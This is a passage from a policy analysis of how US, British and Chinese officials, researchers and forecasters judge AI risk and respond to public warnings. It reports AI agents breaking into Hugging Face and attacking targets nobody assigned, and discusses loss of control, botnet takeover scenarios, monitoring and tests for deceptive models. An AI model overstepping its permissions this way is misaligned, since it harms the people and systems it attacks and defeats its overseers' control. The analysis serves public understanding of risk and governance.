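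Respondents were more cautious when asked more specific questions. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading American companies are trying to build. Most of the rest preferred systems with less autonomy or a narrower purpose.

Respondents also chose which uses of AI should be off-limits, and 96 percent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. This would change little, because American policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions. Support was much lower for the two restrictions at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would limit what the armed forces could do. 56 percent supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52 percent supported a ban on mass surveillance.

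Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Most who wrote in their own answer gave conditional support, often because they doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Yet respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other way of preventing an AI catastrophe they rated. Forty-four percent had confidence in it, compared with 79 percent for testing and evaluating models.

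These views are compatible, since a person can want diplomats to seek an agreement without expecting much from it. The arms control question also covered only weapons. Someone who wants a treaty on autonomous drones may oppose any limit on how fast companies develop AI, so the 61 percent should not count as support for a joint slowdown with China.

One result on international risks looks like an error. More than a third of respondents called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", but no one gave that rating to any other listed risk. Since about a hundred people rated each item, a fault in the questionnaire or the data is a more likely explanation than a real difference in how they saw the risks.

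The press release also overstated the findings on regulation. It said 93 percent favoured "mandatory regulations" for AI-related cyber risks, but that figure comes from the 42 people in the cybersecurity section and combines three options. Twenty-six percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, and the rest of the 93 percent chose standards for individual sectors or a mix of federal and sectoral rules.

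### Why worried officials may not act

Many respondents saw a serious danger but still did not want to put safety first. Eighty-seven percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control, and only 32 percent favoured safety over speed, so roughly half the sample or more must have held both views. They may have expected any loss of control to be brief, or thought that a rival would run the same risk anyway. Because the survey was anonymous, respondents could also report a high risk without having to act on it.

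Officials who want to act may lack the means. Respondents complained that the government had too few technical experts and relied on AI companies for information. One said it had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named the speed of response and 48 percent named laws and regulations.

Serving officials also have to carry out policies they may disagree with. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Many respondents had worked at the Pentagon, but few would have put speed so firmly first. Either IST reached an unusually cautious group or the department's staff are more cautious than its policy. The survey can't show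 which, because IST did not choose participants at random.

### Local officials and national legislators

Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked elected county, municipal and township officials in the United States, most of whom had no special connection to AI, about its likely effects between 2025 and 2050. Of these officials, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation, 59 percent expected more political polarisation and 53 percent expected threats to American democracy. They were also optimistic about innovation in the country, which 62 percent expected AI to benefit. Their worries were about privacy and politics, whereas IST's respondents named weapons first. The two groups chose from different lists, which explains some of the contrast, but it would also be natural for officials to worry most about the harms closest to their own work.

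National legislators are harder to survey. YouGov polled 108 British members of parliament (MPs) in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). While 44 percent were optimistic about AI, only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Only 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The survey predates the parliament elected in 2024, and samples of this size are a weak guide to the whole House of Commons. Pearson and Jeffery polled 103 MPs of the new parliament on other subjects for *What Do British Politicians Think?* and cautioned that the results did not necessarily represent all 650.

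By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI organised by the advocacy group ControlAI, as the group recounts in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. When the campaign began, MPs and their staff had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so they evidently misjudged what their colleagues were willing to say in public. But the signatures do not show how common the concern is, because the campaigners asked for support after explaining their case in person, and the list of supporters leaves out those who declined.

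Signing also required little of the signatories. The Labour MP Alex Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. As Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains, bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Washington, a far larger sample than IST's. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) mainly reports how they use AI, not how dangerous they think it is. In the survey, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Policymakers who ask a chatbot about the dangers of AI are getting their answer from a product of the companies they may have to regulate.

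Evidence about members of Congress comes mostly from what they say in public. *What Washington says about AGI* used a language model to score members' statements and found that only about 20 members took the prospect of AGI seriously. Most members discussed AI in terms of relations with China, and the most conservative were more likely to discuss it only in those terms. A politician who never mentions AGI may still worry about it, so public statements are better evidence of what members think is worth saying than of what they believe.

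Officials' worries about AI vary a great deal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where one member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. A third feared that an AI system with moral objections might stop the American military from using lethal force. All three might tell a pollster that they were concerned about AI, but they would want quite different laws.

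### Comparing officials with AI researchers and forecasters

At first sight, AI researchers seem much calmer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in June and July 2024, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent gave answers about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

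This question shows which risk researchers worry about most, not how likely they think each one is, so a low figure does not mean they think extinction is unlikely. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity might still worry most about fake news, because it is already affecting elections, and she would not be among the 3.4 percent. Another might put the chance at 1 percent and name extinction anyway, because nothing else would be as bad.

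The answer format also makes a large difference. O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers write anything and sorted the replies into about 50 categories, so no worry got more than 11 percent. They counted alignment and control (4.0 percent) and the loss of human agency (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. IST let respondents choose three items from a list, and 39 percent chose "humans gradually ceding agency". The 39 percent and 1.0 percent figures therefore don't show how much more officials worry about this than researchers do. The researchers also answered two years earlier, and only about 5 percent of those invited completed the survey.

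O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately asked an open question. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. IST's results partly support this argument, since half of its respondents did not give usable answers to both catastrophe questions. But an open question cannot show whether someone who names misinformation also sees a serious chance of disaster.

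The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It collected estimates from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, while IST's survey was open.

| Who answered | Event, by 2050 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 10 percent or more, according to 26 percent of respondents; most gave less |
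| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | Median 1 percent if AI progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Median 62 percent |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same smaller event | Median 70 percent |

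The catastrophe in the second row would kill about 80 times as many people as the one in the first, so it should be less likely, yet the typical answer for both is a few percent. This gives no reason to think that national security officials are more alarmed than people who study AI, and the officials may be less alarmed. The gap between the experts' 62 percent and their 1 to 5 percent also shows how much answers depend on the size of the disaster described.

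The experts and superforecasters also estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance of this happening at 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The controls did not count as a restriction on release because the models were already public, but the same month officials also kept OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public.

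## What public warnings by prominent figures have done

Most people in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey already saw a serious chance of AI escaping human control, so a public warning that only repeats the danger would tell them little, but it can still change what they do. News coverage makes it harder for a busy official to put off the subject. Officials with no view may adopt the speaker's if they trust him. A warning can also make officials more willing to act on concerns they already have. A senator who worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but she can quote a Nobel laureate who has said the same thing.

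Few listeners can check a claim about AI, so they judge the person making it. Expertise makes a speaker more credible, but the people who know the newest models best mostly work for the companies that sell them. A researcher who resigns to speak gives up a salary, which makes her harder to dismiss than a chief executive who predicts disaster while continuing to build AI. Listeners also discount speakers they associate with the opposing political party. They take more notice when usual opponents agree, though rivals in the same industry sometimes share interests.

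### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later funded the IST survey, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the month the letter was published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

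In April, the members of the European Parliament who were drafting the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for a summit of world leaders.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

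Of all the public warnings, this statement seems the most likely to have influenced governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it publicly within a day or so and announced an international summit the following week. At that summit, in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street six days before the statement appeared, and that meeting may have mattered more. In Washington the gains did not last, because Trump revoked the safety testing order that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

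### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign.

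This group seemed more credible than the signatories of 2023, because few of its members had anything to sell and they came from both parties. But it had no visible effect on the White House, whose legislative proposals five months later required little of companies. Bannon and his allies made a far smaller request in May 2026, when they appealed for mandatory testing, and that also failed. Bannon's support may have made it safer for other Republicans to criticise AI companies, but it did not outweigh the influence of the people the president listened to.

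The signatories also included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Religious leaders can reach people who would not read a computer scientist's letter, and people are unlikely to suspect them of commercial motives. However, there is no good evidence that their warnings changed a particular decision in Washington or Beijing.

### Laboratory employees ask for a way to slow down

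On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement's signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

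The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and each generation arrives faster than people can understand it. The experts Nolan interviewed said the employees needed the government's help because a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals, and nobody can trust a joint slowdown unless an outsider checks that it is happening.

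The signatories understood the technology, and some were criticising their own employers' direction. But signing required little sacrifice or risk. The statement made a modest request for tools to use later, which committed no one to stopping anything, and because senior executives also signed, junior staff had less reason to fear for their jobs.

### The calls of September 2026

The warnings became much blunter in early September, just after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how they built up over three days. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and said that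 both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied that he agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially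 do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

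Within hours, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The three men's companies build most of the leading American models, so a joint promise to slow down would have been significant, but none of them made one. Amodei had asked Washington to relax antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, which gave each company a reason to wait for the government. The leading companies would also lose much less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from slowing down alone, because they would keep their positions.

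### Trump's reply

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September and answered the chief executives in Ireland on 13 September. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but, as Stanciuc recounts, complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that AI would do "more good than bad", and PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) described him as rejecting greater oversight.

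Trump had two separate reasons. He did not believe that the disaster would happen, and he did not want to lose a lead over China. Another serious incident might change his mind about the disaster, but the argument about China would still stand. Bessent had put that argument more starkly on the day Coxon resigned: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". Someone who holds that view can accept everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still refuse to slow down.

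The warnings may also have been less persuasive because of who gave them. Trump had fallen out with Anthropic in February, and Axios was still calling Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" in late September. Altman and Musk did not have that problem. But Musk had been among the executives who spoke to Trump just before the president cancelled the signing of the voluntary testing order in May, so Trump had reason to wonder how firmly Musk held his new position.

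### Whether the warnings led to the September agreements

Within two weeks of his remarks in Ireland, Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the two governments agreed to hold the SI Dialogue, a regular channel on advanced AI. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Then, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

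The timing fits the idea that the warnings worked. So does some of the content, since both the July signatories and Amodei had asked for international coordination. The chief executives may also have given Trump political cover to talk to Xi about AI safety without American developers accusing him of giving away their lead.

The case against is stronger. Talks with China on AI had been in prospect since the May summit, and governments prepare state visits months in advance, so an essay published about two weeks earlier probably did not prompt the dialogue. Trump also did not sound convinced by the warnings. On 2 October, after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he was still rejecting such calls. Amodei's private meeting with Trump on 28 September came too late to have influenced the dialogue, though it could have affected the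 accord the next day.

The summer's incidents also make it harder to tell what effect the warnings had. Amodei and the July signatories were reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. A hotline for reporting incidents is an obvious response to the same event, so governments might have wanted one even if no chief executive had spoken out. The warnings may have raised the priority of AI at the summit, but that is a guess without an agenda from before 12 September or an account from someone present.

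The accord is a somewhat better case for influence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that developers should put in place:

- controls on what a model can do during training and use, including hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
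- a committee of independent board members that oversees all of this

The outside evaluator resembles the first step in Amodei's plan, as Amodei later noted. But the accord does not promise evaluators the employee-like access he wanted, limit the pace of development, or create any legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The companies had asked the government to help them slow down, but the accord was instead a promise to inspect themselves, which several of them had already begun to do.

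In November Amodei began asking for legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

### Doom marketing and regulatory capture

Many people suspect that AI companies warn of danger because doing so is profitable. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from an AI slowdown if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or making its products sound frighteningly powerful.

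A different charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that if the government can block models that fail independent tests, only rich companies will be able to afford the tests, and developers who publish their models for anyone to use will suffer most.

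Amodei replied that the right rules could deal with the risks, limit the power of the leading companies and leave room for openly published models. According to another Fortune report, he backed a regulator modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers police their own industry under government supervision. He also denied being relentlessly gloomy and blamed that impression on social media clips of his darkest remarks. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) quoted him admitting that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" and that the best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer".

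Marketing is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. One of Amodei's critics complained to him in August that his pessimism was turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. Frightening talk may still attract investors, but it is a risky way to advertise if it also repels voters. It is also hard to see how Anthropic gained when its head of alignment research said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

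Anthropic's share prospectus warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while also laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors, so the warning deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. However, the same threat of lawsuits leads companies to list as many risks as their lawyers can identify.

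The capture charge is harder to answer because testing rules may favour large companies even if the people who proposed them were sincere. Yet such rules can also hurt those companies. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Two days later the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The controls were much cruder than what Amodei had asked for, but they showed that a company calling for such powers could be the first to suffer from them.

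Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks governments should not rely on him. He points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He particularly distrusts the embedded evaluators, arguing that they will depend on Anthropic if it pays them well and will soon apply for jobs there if it pays them badly. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors are backed by law. That is a good argument against stopping at Anthropic's voluntary version, but a weaker one against Amodei's full proposal, since he wanted governments to require evaluators at the other companies.

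How companies respond to proposed laws is a better test of their sincerity than essays are. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills that would have required outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's defenders can point out that Altman has since accepted outside evaluators and delayed the company's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

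People with less to gain are not necessarily taken more seriously. Coxon gave up a lucrative career, and his interviews ran on Fox News and CNN, but the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, dismissed him as a "random guy" whom television had suddenly presented as an expert. Amodei has standing, but he also has a company to promote. Coxon lost some of his standing when he left that company.

### Einstein's warning and what it helped start

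Scientists have warned governments about a dangerous technology before. In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He knew Washington would not listen to him, so he and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, enlisted Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. It told him that a new kind of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The letter urged Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists and help speed up their research.

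Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter in person that October. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first got only $6,000 for experiments. American work sped up in 1941, after British scientists showed in detail that a bomb was feasible. The letter helped to start the American programme, but the full-scale Manhattan Project needed much stronger technical evidence. The United States would probably have built a bomb eventually without the letter.

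The scientists had good reason to worry, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and the German army was already looking into weapons. But the German programme never came close to building a bomb, so Einstein's warning had helped the United States win a race against a rival that was far behind. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

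### Bohr and Franck ask for restraint

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned British and American leaders that a secret bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. He wanted them to tell Moscow about the project before they used the weapon, as a first step towards international control. Churchill was hostile when they met in May, while Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August. When the two leaders met in September, they rejected his proposal and agreed to have him investigated in case he leaked secrets to the Russians.

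Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried again in June 1945. The group, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Days later, a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

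Bohr and Franck's group were as expert as Einstein's circle and correctly predicted an arms race, but their remedies might not have prevented it. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the bomb, and Stalin might have built one whatever Roosevelt told him. Secrecy also kept the scientists from using public attention to put pressure on anyone. Amodei and Coxon were able to use public attention this way, but it did not get them a slowdown.

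Einstein asked Roosevelt to start work that would make his country stronger. Bohr and Franck asked leaders to share or hold back an advantage they already had, in the hope that a rival would respond well. Leaders have responded to AI warnings in a similar way so far. Washington acted quickly on the warning about Mythos's hacking skills because it could patch software without slowing AI development. It rejected a slowdown that would have put its lead over China at risk. These are only a few cases, and the officials of 1944 were fighting a world war, but the comparison suggests that leaders pay more attention to what they would have to do in response to a warning than to how alarming it is.

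### When alarm speeds up a race

A warning that AI could overwhelm humanity also implies that AI could become immensely powerful. A listener who doubts that anyone will lose control of it may accept only the claim about power, and conclude that his country should get there first. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" fits this reaction. But he had cancelled the May signing for the same reason, so the remark does not show that the September warnings made him more eager to race, and at most shows that they did not persuade him to stop.

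The companies themselves provide clearer evidence, because people who were unusually worried about AI created two of those now racing each other. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled the most advanced AI. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to build AI more carefully. Altman remarked in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, might have done more than anyone else to speed up its arrival. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front pulls its competitors towards better safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

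Warnings can also have the opposite effect, as at the 2023 summit, where Chinese and American officials signed the same declaration, which did not require either country to give up an advantage. Amodei has tried to make a larger request acceptable in Washington by promising that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep American controls on exports to China. This may be the only version of a slowdown that the White House would consider. But people in China follow the American debate closely (a Fudan University web page has summarised Anthropic's proposal for a pause), and a reader in Beijing could take Amodei's essay as a plan for keeping China behind.

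## How Chinese leaders and experts see AI risk

Beijing has issued warnings about AI, several of them from Xi Jinping. On 25 April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judged that Xi's language on safety went further than at the Politburo's previous study session on AI, in 2018, and possibly further than in any of his earlier statements.

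Xi Jinping made his fullest public remarks on AI risk on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws and warning systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

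Other senior officials have used similar language. In January 2025 one of China's top seven officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition over AI, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing research group that works on AI safety. Premier Li Qiang's remark about "technological runaway" followed in June 2026. Newsweek published an interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to China began. Xie advised the two countries to "check brakes before setting off" and warned against an "iron curtain" in AI, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. In the same answer he also promoted Chinese technology, praising the latest model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

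Xi's emphasis changes with his audience. When he met Trump in the Oval Office on 24 September, he said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Eight weeks later, at an economic summit in Shenzhen, he described AI and the digital economy to Asia-Pacific leaders as "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to apply AI broadly (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi, 2026). His passage on AI did not mention loss of control.

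### What official statements can show

The Politburo meets in private, and outsiders see only the summary that state media publish. Official accounts of diplomatic meetings are also selective. According to the Chinese account of the September talks, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

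The word "control" is also ambiguous. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, seemed to her to use it even more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in general. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and that Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western safety researchers do.

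Xi also had a new organization to promote in Shanghai. The day before he spoke, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which is based in the city. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while China's own models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she argues, China has to show that it shares other countries' worries if it wants to lead on AI governance. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

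A Chinese leader's statements can have effects even if they are insincere, because officials and companies treat them as guidance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on which models Chinese companies may publish.

Censorship makes it harder to judge how widely people share the official view. Chinese newspapers do not attack Xi's AI policy, so published praise for it is weak evidence that people support it. Disagreement is more informative, and Chinese experts disagree in print about how serious the risk of losing control of AI is, probably because the leadership has not settled the question.

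### Political security, social stability, misuse and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for at least four concerns.

Political security, or protecting the Party's hold on power, has shaped most of China's AI regulations so far. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Shanghai conference, reports that contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, such as keeping chatbots off politically sensitive subjects. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners who hope for a consensus with Beijing that parts of what the Chinese state calls AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, Beijing would consider a model safer if it reliably refused to discuss the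 1989 Tiananmen killings, which people almost anywhere else would call censorship.

Risks to social stability include harms that could make people angry or poor. For example, China has banned AI "partners" for minors, and its scholars write about lost jobs and wealth that goes only to the companies behind AI. Local leaders have a personal stake in preventing these harms because their superiors assess them on job creation and social stability as well as innovation.

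Chinese official language is closest to Washington's on misuse, but Graylin found that Chinese regulators paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. He still expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about hackers and terrorists than to proposals about AI escaping control, which he thinks are unlikely to win support.

Other evidence suggests that concern about loss of control is growing. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's annual report found that concern in China had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies deployed more agents that act on their own. Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers grew by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. These findings are compatible with Graylin's, since regulators can spend most of their time enforcing content rules while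 researchers and standards bodies prepare for agents. Paul Triolo, who was also in Shanghai, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

### How experts reach the leadership

Some experts speak to the Politburo directly. Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the April 2025 session, warned publicly three months later that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Outsiders do not know whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) lectured at the January 2026 session on future industries, according to SinoInsider's *Xi’s policies reveal plan to leverage finance and tech* (2026).

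CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also tests AI models. In February 2026 it added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The leadership therefore gets advice from an institution that has begun to test models for loss of control, although Yu's lecture was about future industries as a whole.

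The best sign that experts influence what Chinese leaders say is a similarity in wording. ChinaTalk noticed that the official summary of Xi's remarks in April 2025 closely resembled documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association had handed out at a summit in Paris two months earlier. Leading Chinese institutions launched the association that February, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Officials may have borrowed from the experts, or both may have drawn on drafts already circulating inside the government.

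Technical standards bodies turn leaders' general phrases into requirements that engineers can follow, but loss of control is still a minor part of these detailed rules. The most important body is the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, where the computer scientist Zhou Bowen is among the leaders of the AI safety group. The committee's 90-page report on AI agents deals mainly with near-term problems such as leaked data and agents that use tools without permission. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An earlier TC260 guideline on responding to AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

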